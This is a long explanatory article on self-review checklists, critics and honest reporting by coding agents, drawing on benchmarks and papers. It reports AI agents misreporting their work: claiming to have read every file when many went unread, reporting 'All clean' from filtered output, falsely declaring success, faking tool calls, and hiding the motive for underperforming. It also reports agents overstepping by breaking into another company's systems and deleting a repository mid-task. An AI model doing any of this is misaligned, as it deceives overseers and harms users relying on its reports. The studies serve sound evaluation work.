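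Two of the four critic designs were "task-first", with a checklist based on the task alone. In the other two, called "claim-guided", the critic also tried to disprove every claim by the author that something worked.

### What the 17 designs added

The tasks came from two public benchmarks with automatic graders. In Terminal-Bench, models do jobs through a command line, such as configuring a web server. In SWE-bench Verified, they fix issues in real software projects. Zhang and colleagues used about 30 tasks from each and planned three trials per model and task. They tested two versions of Qwen, two of DeepSeek, and one each of GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, with a smaller and cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as the critic for all of them. Without an added check, the models solved on average 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench trials and 70.9% of the SWE-bench trials.

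The table shows the range of average gains across the designs in each layer. Cost is relative to running the same models without a check and includes the critic and any revisions.

| Layer | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench (points) | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
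| Reminder (3 designs) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Completion gate (8 designs) | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× for rejections, 1.13× for an early recheck | 1.48–1.56× for rejections, 1.20× for an early recheck |
| Separate critic (4 designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

These averages hide large differences between models. The next table shows the worst and best result for any single model in each layer, and how often a model did worse with the check than without it.

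| Layer | Terminal-Bench, worst to best (points) | SWE-bench, worst to best (points) | Results below the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | −8.3 to +8.0 | −5.7 to +12.6 | 9 of 28 |
| Reminder | −3.6 to +14.3 | −4.6 to +14.9 | 11 of 42 |
| Completion gate | −10.7 to +17.9 | −9.2 to +13.8 | 27 of 112 |
| Separate critic | −1.2 to +19.0 | −3.4 to +20.7 | 5 of 56 |

Results fell below the baseline more often when the agent checked its own work (about a quarter of results) than when a critic checked it (9%). Kimi-K2.7-Code did worse on Terminal-Bench with 10 of the 13 self-checking designs, but a critic raised its SWE-bench score by 14 to 21 points. Qwen3.7-Max improved on Terminal-Bench with all 17 designs but lost 5.7 points on SWE-bench when a gate prompted it to run and check its work.

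Much of this variation could be chance. The smallest differences, 1.1 or 1.2 points, correspond to a single trial. If the trials were independent, the standard error would be roughly 7 to 8 points for one model's gain and nearly 3 points for the average over seven models. This probably overstates the noise, because a model solves some tasks every time and others never. Still, average gains of 1 or 2 points and a 3-point loss for one model are weak evidence that a design helps or harms. The designs were also compared with nearly the same baseline runs, so Qwen3.7-Max may have gained 17 times out of 17 partly because its baseline runs happened to score low. The results for the critic are more convincing because all eight averages are clearly positive.

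The wording and role of a message mattered too. The same standing instruction raised the SWE-bench score by 3.9 points as a system message and lowered it by 1.1 as part of the user's request. Reminders after edits worked better in the user role on Terminal-Bench, but worse in that role on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues recommend a short instruction in the system prompt and reminders after edits. The reminders added little overhead because the agents wrote less overall, generating 14% to 25% fewer output tokens (units of text) on Terminal-Bench. This seems to be the study's strongest evidence for self-checking, though the average gains are small.

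### Why Zhang and colleagues advise against a gate

They advise against completion gates because the gains are limited for the cost and reopening the work doesn't consistently improve it. The gate that told the agent to reread its changes added less than a point on either benchmark. Falsely telling the agent that its work had been rejected did better. On Terminal-Bench, agents typically took 12 to 19 further steps after a rejection in the user role, compared with 4 to 6 after the request to reread, and they changed files in 86% to 96% of the rejected runs. More than half of the baseline runs had ended in correct work, so many of these agents were probably changing work that was already right. A developer who sends false rejections may also teach users, and perhaps later models, to discount real ones.

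The main argument against gates is their cost. The best gate, an early rejection, gained 6.2 points on SWE-bench, about as much as the best critic's 6.6. But it raised the cost to roughly one and a half times the baseline, while critics added at most 4%. The early request to recheck was a cheaper compromise. It gained 4.8 and 4.1 points on the two benchmarks and raised costs by 13% and 20%.

The critic cost little partly because its model, Qwen3.7-Plus, is cheap. It costs $1.19 per million output tokens, compared with $5.37 for Qwen3.7-Max, whose work it reviewed. It also reviewed the work of DeepSeek V4-Flash, which is cheaper than the critic at $0.30. A team that used its best model as the critic would pay more than these figures suggest.

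It is also unclear which feature of the critic helped. The critic worked in a fresh conversation, but it was also a different model from any of the authors, had far longer instructions than the gates, and reopened the work only when it found something to object to. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a gate that gave the author the critic's instructions, or a critic that was the same model as the author. Their results therefore support the combination of these features, but don't show how well a self-review would do with an equally demanding checklist.

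Showing the critic the author's trajectory did not consistently help. The highest gains on Terminal-Bench, up to 9.5 points, came with the trajectory included, but the best design on SWE-bench used only the task and the diff. Including the trajectory also made the critic 29% to 43% more expensive, so Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default.

More review raised accuracy further on Terminal-Bench. One claim-guided critic with the diff reached 62.7% at $0.47 per trial. Allowing up to four rounds of review and revision raised this to 66.1% at $0.77. Four critics who each reviewed the same version once, with their objections combined into one message, reached 65.8% at $0.62. This cost less than repeated rounds because the author revised only once. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%.

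A third set of 18 tasks asked for things that people look at or play with, such as a brick-breaking game or a spreadsheet. Human raters compared the results with and without a check, not knowing which was which. The net preference, meaning the share of comparisons that the checked version won minus the share it lost, was −3.2 points for the standing instruction and the reminder, +2.7 for a gate and between +13.2 and +23.8 for the critics. Most of the critics' advantage came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, with net preferences of 71 to 92 points. The other six models averaged about 4 to 13 points, still above the self-checks.

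The choice of tasks limits how far these results generalize. Zhang and colleagues selected Terminal-Bench tasks after a pilot with four of the seven models, to include easy, intermediate and hard ones. They adjusted the SWE-bench set after seeing baseline results, to include tasks with room for improvement as well as tasks that the models always solved. These choices make differences between designs easier to see, but the gains on an ordinary mix of work could be smaller. The study also used only one critic model, so it isn't possible to tell how much the results depend on the critic's ability. The graders tested whether the work met the task's requirements, so faults outside those requirements, such as a token in a log file, went largely unmeasured.

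Developers who have built gates into products report larger improvements, but from less controlled comparisons. In *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (2026), Vivek Trivedy of LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, describes a gate that reminds the agent to check its work against the task before it exits. Trivedy reports that the company's coding agent went from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model. However, the team also rewrote the instructions, gave the agent a map of its working directory, warned it about time limits and adjusted how much it reasoned at each stage. The reasoning setting alone made a difference of about ten points in one comparison (53.9% against 63.6%), so the gate could account for most of the improvement or almost none. Trivedy says the most common failure was that the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code,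 decided it looked fine and stopped, which matches the evidence from Zhang and colleagues.

### How another check repairs or breaks the work

The regex-log task shows what a gate and a critic each contribute. The agent must write a regular expression (a text search pattern) that finds dates in log lines that also contain an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that worked only if the address came before the date. Without a check, it ran 39 tests of its own, which all passed, and submitted a pattern that failed the grader.

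In another run, a gate falsely rejected the work. MiniMax ran 26 more tests without a failure, then tried a line with the date first, which the pattern didn't match. It reread the requirement, saw that it didn't specify an order, and fixed the pattern. In a third run, the critic tried the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", got no match and reported that the work met seven of eight requirements. The author's first correction didn't work either, but the author had a failing example to test against and eventually got the pattern right.

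MiniMax could repair the fault in both runs once it knew about it, whether it found the fault in the time the gate gave it or learned of it from the critic. In this it was much like the models in the earlier experiments that fixed checklist items after learning they had failed them. The critic also caught a fault that Qwen3.7-Max had missed when translating an old COBOL program into Python. The model's own comparisons had all passed, but when the critic tried a payment larger than the account balance, the Python version wrote a minus sign that the original format had no room for, which made the record one character too long.

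A check can also damage the work. In the task git-multibranch, the agent sets up a Git server that publishes the contents of two branches as web pages. Kimi-K2.7-Code had finished the setup and tested the full workflow when a gate required it to run what it had built the way it really gets used. It pushed test text to both branches, which put the text on the published pages, then left it there and failed the grader. In the baseline run, the same model restored the expected contents after its tests and passed.

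Qwen3.7-Max failed the same task in a different way. It had a standing instruction to run its work, and it deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also deleted the script that published the pages. It rebuilt the repository, but the result failed the final test, while the model's baseline run passed.

Both agents did what the instruction asked, but they ran their tests directly on the work they were delivering, so any test that changed it changed the result. The critic's instructions forbid this kind of testing and send all temporary files to a separate folder, but the instructions for self-checking had no such rule. A self-review checklist for work on servers, databases or published pages needs an item requiring the agent to test on a copy, or to restore the original state and confirm that it has done so.

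Other failures came from checking the wrong property. In one task the agent had to speed up a database query. After four reminders, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that its version gave the same output as the original and ran about 320 times faster. But the grader compared it with a reference solution, and it took 0.82 seconds against a limit of about 0.64. In the baseline run, the same model had timed several candidates against each other and chosen the fastest. Telling an agent to run something evidently doesn't determine what it checks. On Terminal-Bench, agents ran some command within two turns of 90% to 97% of the reminders sent in the user role after edits, but ran a recognisable check after only 58% to 72%.

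### Adding an instruction to the prompt

A developer can try to settle that by naming a method in the request. In September 2026 the programmer Dan Luu tested 26 versions of a prompt on one demanding task. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness had to implement Zstandard, a widely used data compression format, in the programming language Rust. Luu explains in an earlier post about the same task that the agents had the format's published specification but no internet access, and never saw the tests used to grade them. He ran each version 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at very high effort, and counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

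One version, called "Default", added no instruction and scored well above average. The others added instructions to use particular testing methods or tools, or to do a general check, and none did dramatically better than Default.

| Added instruction | What the agents did | Result compared with no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Audit first" | 152 of 160 audited the code after writing it, and 151 reported an issue and changed something | About the same on average, at a much higher cost |
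| "Audit and fuzz risky areas" | Mostly ignored it at medium effort and followed it at very high effort | No clear improvement |
| "Make no mistakes" | Behaved as they did without it | Slightly higher score, probably by chance |

Despite its name, "Audit first" called for an audit after the implementation, which makes it the closest of the three to a self-review before release. It scored best of all the versions at very high effort but below average at medium effort. Luu thinks audits may really help at one setting and hurt at the other, but considers there to be too little evidence to tell. The agents usually chose sensible parts of the code to audit, but then often repeated the mistake they had made when writing it.

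In nearly every audit, the agent reported an issue and made a change, but the hidden tests showed no matching improvement overall. An agent that has to look for problems will usually find something to change, so a reported issue is a poor guide to whether the audit was useful.

In 42 of the runs, the agent handed the audit to an independent agent. These runs scored worse than the others, apparently the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. The two results are hard to compare because in Luu's experiment the agent doing the work decided whether to call in a reviewer, and it may have done so when the work was going badly. In their critic designs, Zhang and colleagues gave every piece of finished work to a reviewer, with instructions that the agent that did the work hadn't written.

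Fuzzing, the other half of the second instruction, means feeding a program large numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. When the agents followed the instruction, they picked the parts of the format where mistakes were common. But most of their random inputs weren't valid Zstandard data, so the program rejected them before running the difficult code. Many agents also looked only for crashes and didn't check whether the output was correct.

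Luu saw the same pattern with nearly every method he named. The agents used it briefly, on something easy, and relied on their ordinary tests for the rest:

- QuickCheck is a library that tests whether a general property of the code holds for many generated inputs. All the agents with this instruction used it, but 63 of 160 runs checked only one property.
- Differential testing compares independent implementations of the same thing. No agent wrote two full implementations, and where they did write a part twice, they tended to put the same bug in both.
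- Verus can prove mathematically that code meets its specification. The agents never applied it to their actual code, and some of their proofs assumed the very statement they set out to prove.
- Test-driven development means writing tests before code. It doubled the number of tests, but many of them avoided the hard cases, and the programs were worse than with no instruction.

In fuzzing, the superficial versions lacked random inputs with a valid structure. The agent generated such inputs in 10 of the 160 runs with a plain fuzzing instruction, and half of those runs found real bugs.

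One error that Luu describes shows the difference between a weak test and a useful one. Part of the format defines a number from two bytes with the formula `byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`. Many agents wrote a bitwise "or" (`|`) in place of the second plus sign. If the second byte is 0, both versions give the same answer, so a test with that value passes. A test with a first byte of 0 and a second byte of 1 catches the error, because the correct answer is 32,768 and the faulty code gives 32,512. Some agents proved properties of this calculation with a theorem-proving tool and still wrote the wrong version.

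Luu also tried ready-made sets of testing instructions. One, which came to more than 20,000 tokens with its reference material, raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at very high effort without making the programs more correct. He suspects that such documents fail because they are written like tutorials for beginners, giving the model information it already has instead of steering it away from its usual behavior.

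The instructions Luu wrote himself in about two minutes got the highest score. They told the agent to name the areas likely to hide subtle bugs, state the plausible misreadings of each, and find an input for which the readings give different results. They also told it to work out risky results again in a fresh context, but the agent almost never did this. Luu doesn't take the exact ranking seriously because the leading scores were close. He also ran only one main task with one model, wrote the results up quickly, and had found more than 100 set-up errors in the earlier version of the experiment.

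That earlier post has a comparison relevant to completion gates. Luu had agents at medium effort work on the same task repeatedly, telling them that bugs remained but not what the bugs were. For the same money, a single run at the highest effort setting did better on average. Starting each round with an empty conversation did worse than continuing the old one. Clearing the conversation removes the reasoning behind a bad solution, but the solution itself is still in the files, and the agent tends to build on it. Luu often finds it better to discard a piece of code and have the agent write it again.

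Even an agent that follows good instructions can end up with a useless check. Zstandard encodes some data in one direction and decodes it in the other, and agents often got the order wrong. In one run with Luu's own instructions, the agent identified this risk, derived the expected result separately, audited the code and wrote a test for it. But the test data happened to read the same forwards and backwards, so the faulty program passed.

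## Whether agents carry out the checks they report

A ticked item is the agent's statement about its own work, and does not prove that the agent carried out the check. Suppose the agent that changed the session length answers yes to gptme's question about whether the tests run and pass. It may never have run the tests, in which case its record contains no command for them. It may have run only the tests for `session.py`, although the change also affects the login page, in which case the recorded command covers too little. Or it may have run everything, seen two failures and reported a pass anyway, in which case the recorded output contradicts the tick. An agent can also run a check in full, report it honestly and still miss the fault, but that is a problem of skill.

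### Reviews that left files unread

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared what agents claimed to have read with what they had actually read. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks, each ending in a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of the settings for a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files)
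- a release check, with a go or no-go decision on a new version of a payments service (221 files, 11,477 lines)
- a review of mathematical proofs before sign-off (240 files)
- a planning brief drawn from a software team's backlog (519 documents)

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set. In the release check, for example, one function confirms that the caller may use the first account in a batch but then posts entries to every account in it. The tasks involved no broken tools or missing files, and every set fitted into each proprietary model's context window. The prompt asked the agents to explain the scope of their review.

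The researchers used the record of tool calls to determine which files each agent had read. They counted a file as touched if a tool's output included at least one line that appeared in no other file in the set, even if the agent saw nothing else in that file. Another model then compared each final report with the list of untouched files. It sorted the incomplete reviews into those that falsely claimed to be complete, those that didn't mention the gap and those that disclosed it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading.

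The agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either explicitly claimed a complete review (52.8%) or did not mention the gap (27.5%). The table shows the proprietary models, with 100 runs each except for Gemini, which refused the three tasks involving code.

| Model | Touched every file | Falsely claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Disclosed the gap | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
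|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |

Four open-weight models fell in the same range, at 65% to 85%.

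Most of these were partial checks, though in a few the agent did almost none of the work. In one run, Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proof files but reported reading them all in full. In a release check, Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files and wrote "I read all 221 modules", adding that this was "not a sample". One of the 46 files it never opened contained a planted defect, which it missed. In another run, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent, which had opened only 136. In a different run, Opus 5 reported a partial check honestly. It said it had read about 100 files in full, named the groups it hadn't, and listed the patterns it had searched them for.

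Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. These figures combine tasks of different difficulty, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of unread files. Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed even more (76.8%), partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to find. But reading clearly mattered, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their context and only 1.8% when some or all of those lines had not.

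One remedy is to divide the reading among subagents, separate instances that each take part of the work. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in 600 runs and forbidding them in another 600. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of misleading reviews still fell from about 276 to 183. Sonnet 5 was an exception, with 45 misleading reviews without subagents and 48 with them. A main agent may be repeating what its subagents told it, and Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can do this without verifying their claims.

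These rates probably overstate the problem for a routine check before a commit. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. An agent reviewing a 12-line diff has much less to skip. Silence about unread files may also not always be misleading, since a selective review can be sensible, but more than half of the incomplete runs included explicit false claims.

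A good result on one kind of report may not carry over to another. Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, according to a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5 by the company Digital Applied (2026). Yet on OverclaimBench, 40 of Fable 5's 53 incomplete reviews were misleading.

### False claims in everyday work reports

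Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary development work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 work reports, at most one per session, from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared the reports with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

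To see what kinds of claims go wrong, they also studied 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some fell into more than one category:

- 69% overstated what the work achieved.
- 13% misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check.
- 12% gave a wrong or unproven technical explanation.
- 8% attributed real evidence to the wrong source, file or version.

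Only 13 of the 339 claims were wrong about which actions the agent had taken or when. In most cases the agent had done real work but overstated what it achieved. However, the sample includes only problems that users noticed, and users are more likely to notice a broken feature than a test that never ran.

In one case, an agent ran a code checker but filtered its output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed how many files the tool had checked and that it had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but that line can appear alongside error messages, and a later check found a formatting error. In another case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to a branch in the main repository, but the pull request it was meant to update followed a branch in a contributor's copy. An agent could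 truthfully tick "tests pass" and "changes pushed" here without having updated the pull request.

Sorting out such a claim after a user objected took another 4.3 user messages on average, and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent activity.

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the preceding record and instructions based on their categories. They also gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector had a detection rate of 87% and a precision of 91%, compared with 60% and 79% for the simple request. Specific questions therefore seem to help a model check a report, although the two methods differed in other ways. The researchers used their own labels as the standard, so the detector may share some of their errors. It was also sometimes too strict. For example, it flagged a claim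 that an installation command had created a file because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

Other models have done much worse at similar work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that report success when the system's state shows they failed. In simulated customer service, for example, an agent might tell a traveller that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. Agents falsely reported success in 45% to 48% of the failed runs for an airline and a shop, but in only 3% of those for a telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani cautions that only one setting allowed such checks, so something else about the tasks may explain the difference.

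Advani also examined older coding agents that recorded "success" or "fail" for their own tasks. The agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. Advani excluded two other agent designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. That status carried no information, and the same is true of a checklist item that an agent always ticks.

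Five language models then judged whether the customer-service agents had succeeded. Advani measured how often each judge gave a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a real one, where guessing would give 0.5. The best result was 0.64, and no judge scored above 0.58 when its prompt listed five completion criteria to verify. The judges tended to trust confident wording. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs scored about 0.83. If a person reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier would catch 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%, though half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. FaithDetector's better results may come from its newer model or from checking individual claims against the record.

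The text of a report can contain statistical hints that it is false, but it cannot prove that a check took place, because an agent can write the same sentence whether or not it ran the test. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) makes this argument formally using the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. Even the most capable reader therefore cannot learn from a report anything about the agent's actions that did not affect its wording.

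Shin also tested whether six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, followed required procedures. One task required the models to scan files for personal data, mask it and then analyse the files. They skipped the masking in 96% of sessions. Another task required them to record a reason for each decision, which they did in 97% of sessions. Shin's headline finding is that no model ever read files one at a time as required, but this is weaker evidence because the prompt for those sessions only asked the models to check the files. When Shin explicitly banned reading files in batches, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time, while GPT-4o never did. A checklist item should therefore name the shortcut it forbids, though some models will take it anyway.

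### What happens as the list grows

A longer checklist gives an agent more chances to leave something out. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that, in tests with up to ten instructions, models followed individual instructions fairly reliably but were less likely to follow all of them as the number grew. Small failure rates compound, as they do for false alarms. An agent that carries out each item 98% of the time, independently of the others, would complete all eight Hermes items about 85% of the time and all 15 gptme items about 74% of the time.

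Models also tend to follow each instruction less reliably when given many. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which 20 models had to include between 10 and 500 specified keywords in a text. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a certain number of keywords, then declined sharply. Published self-review lists are at the short end of this range, but an agent reads them along with its other standing instructions, which may be much longer.

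Part of the decline comes from conflicts between pairs of instructions, which *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) finds become more common as a list grows. Limits on word count, sentence count and words per sentence may be easy to meet two at a time but hard to meet together. A checklist that requires both a minimal change and tests for every edge case creates a similar conflict, and the agent has to decide which item to neglect.

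The timing of an instruction also affects whether a model follows it. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested three models on more than 8,000 prompts that combined a task with formatting rules. Compliance with the rules fell by 2% to 21% when the model also had a task to do, and it fell most for rules about the end of the response. Emphasising the rule and repeating it at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100%, but this became unreliable when several rules applied at once. The tests used single exchanges, not long agent runs, but the result supports presenting a checklist just before release as well as at the start.

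Some instructions are also easier to follow because compliance is easy to see. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared a chatbot's behavior with its instructions in two studies. Rules that could be checked by counting, such as a two-sentence limit on replies, changed its behavior, though it still didn't comply fully. A firmer instruction not to praise users may have reduced the praise, but the chatbot still praised them in half of its replies, and an instruction to challenge them had no effect. This is a reason to write checklist items like "run the full test suite" rather than "be thorough".

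### Training a model to report its own failures

A developer can also try to make the answers more honest through training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a request, a further message asks for a "confession", which is in effect a self-review checklist that the model writes itself. The model lists the explicit and implicit requirements its answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, gives the evidence, and reports any uncertainties.

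A separate model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. The score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so during training a model can cheat on the task, admit it and receive both rewards. This is meant to remove the incentive to hide a failure. In one example, a model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong, and admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

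Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but an honest one can point to the trick, which is easy to verify. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, they earn more reward than false ones. In an experiment with a deliberately weak judge, the model learned to give answers that fooled the judge, while its confessions became more accurate.

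Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke a requirement and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all answers, including those with no violation, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. Results varied between tests. After training, the model usually confessed more clearly, but it seemed to get worse at confessing in a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

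Most of the missed violations came from confusion. An agent that mistakenly believes the session length is in seconds is unaware of its error, so training it to be honest would not expose the error. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer a confession's questions honestly without revealing problems that nobody thought to ask about. The method is better suited to revealing skipped steps and known shortcuts than misunderstandings, and it was still a small-scale experiment.

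According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI had already tried another kind of training against false claims, in which it gave models impossible tasks and rewarded them for reporting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were still misleading. The training may have reduced the problem without removing it, or learning to report that a task is impossible may not carry over to reporting that a review was stopped early.

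### What to ask for instead of a tick

Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of completion name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. A checklist can require the same details:

| Ticked item | Evidence to require instead | What the evidence doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | The exact command, its complete output and the commit it ran on | That the tests cover the behavior that matters |
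| I reviewed every file | The files and line ranges that the agent opened, taken from the harness's record | That it understood what it read |
| The diff contains no secrets | The scanner's command and output, and the range of commits it covered | That there are no secrets in a form the scanner doesn't recognise |
| Database queries use parameters | The file and line of every query in the change | That the agent found every query |
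| The fix is live | The version number of the running service | That the fix works under users' conditions |

The command and its scope show whether the check ran and how much it covered. Complete output makes a misreported result easier to spot. The agent that reported "All clean" could have quoted its filtered line accurately, so the checklist item has to require the unfiltered output or the tool's exit code, which signals success or failure.

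A model can invent plausible test output, so the harness should copy the output from its own record, or a script should check the agent's quotation against that record. The agent must not be able to alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a grader to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

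Even a genuine record of reading doesn't show that the agent checked the text. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a defective step and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs the model approved the proof and corrected the step when restating it, apparently without noticing the difference. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the defective one had none. PROBE's requirement to quote numbered lines exactly would help, because a script could detect that the restated step doesn't match the file.

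The form should also allow an agent to answer "partly" or "not checked", and to explain what is missing. If it can answer only yes or no, an agent that has read 167 of 221 files must either overclaim or leave out work it has done. Yang and colleagues also warn that if developers penalise only false claims, an agent can avoid the penalty by claiming almost nothing. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added an explanatory tooltip in seven places but had missed one, and a useful correction would keep the claim about the other six.

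Agents may fail to act on evidence of an error even when it is in the record. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The exact figures are uncertain because a model made these judgements. Agents could easily also ignore evidence that a checklist requires them to quote. For example, an agent may paste the output of a failed test into its checklist and tick the item anyway, so a script should read the result and block the release where it can.

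## How many faults agents find in their own work

It is hard to tell from finished work how often an agent misses a fault even when it honestly carries out its checks. The agent drafts, tests and repairs in one run, so the finished work shows which faults remain but not which were present when the agent checked.

### Replaying the first complete solution

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) got around this by rebuilding each agent's first draft. They ran ten models three times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a newer version of the command-line benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used. Three language models read the record of each run and marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution it could have handed in. They also noted whether the output of the agent's next check exposed an error. The researchers then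 replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the task's environment and ran the official grader on the result.

In one task, the agent had to complete a proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. GLM-5.2 wrote a full proof and compiled it, but Coq rejected one step. The model corrected that step, compiled the proof again and finished. The grader failed the replayed first draft and passed the final version, so the fault counts as both detected and repaired.

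The agents checked 99.5% of their complete drafts, although the harness's instructions didn't ask them to. Luo and colleagues counted any inspection of a complete draft as a check, even listing a file to see that it exists. Zhang and colleagues, who looked for checks between edits instead, had found that agents seldom check their work unprompted. The agents' checks passed 90.3% of the correct drafts. When a check indicated an error, the draft was wrong 92.7% of the time. The table shows the other main results for six of the ten models.

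| Model | First draft correct (%) | Wrong drafts detected (%) | Detected faults repaired (%) | Clean results that were right (%) | Final work correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 29.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9 | 71.5 | 25.4 | 43.9 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 40.6 | 48.9 | 67.9 | 55.8 | 77.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 75.7 | 62.8 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 77.5 |
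| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 64.2 | 78.7 |
| Average of all ten | 31.9 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 57.3 |

The stronger models detected a smaller share of their own faults. This is probably because a weak model's wrong drafts often don't run at all, which any check reveals, while GPT-5.5 makes fewer such mistakes and its others are harder to see. The stronger models were much better at repairing faults. Across the ten models, repair rate and final score had a correlation of 0.98, though general ability would raise both.

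The 61.4% covers only the checks made before the agent's first repair. Later checks found more faults. GPT-5.5 improved from 49% to 79% correct, a gain of 29 points, but the faults exposed by its first check account for only about 19 of those points. On the other hand, the researchers counted an error as detected if it was visible in the output, even if the agent overlooked it. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 records that people had corrected by hand, the three judges gave fully matching labels in 77% to 87% of cases.

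Luo and colleagues then tried to train this skill. They let a small model write a draft, then had GLM-5.2 take over the conversation to check and repair it. They kept the runs that ended in a correct solution and trained the small model to imitate only GLM-5.2's part. This raised the share of tasks solved by 9.7 to 16.9 points for three Qwen3.5 models, compared with 1.1 to 8.6 points for training on GLM-5.2's own complete solutions. On average, 5.5 points of the gain came from better first drafts and 7.2 from the work done after them. GLM-5.2 followed long instructions that amounted to a self-review checklist. It had to list the task's success conditions, accept only evidence produced after the last relevant change, never take the expected result from the code under test, and run destructive tests on a copy. The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the small models had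 to learn the habits without the list.

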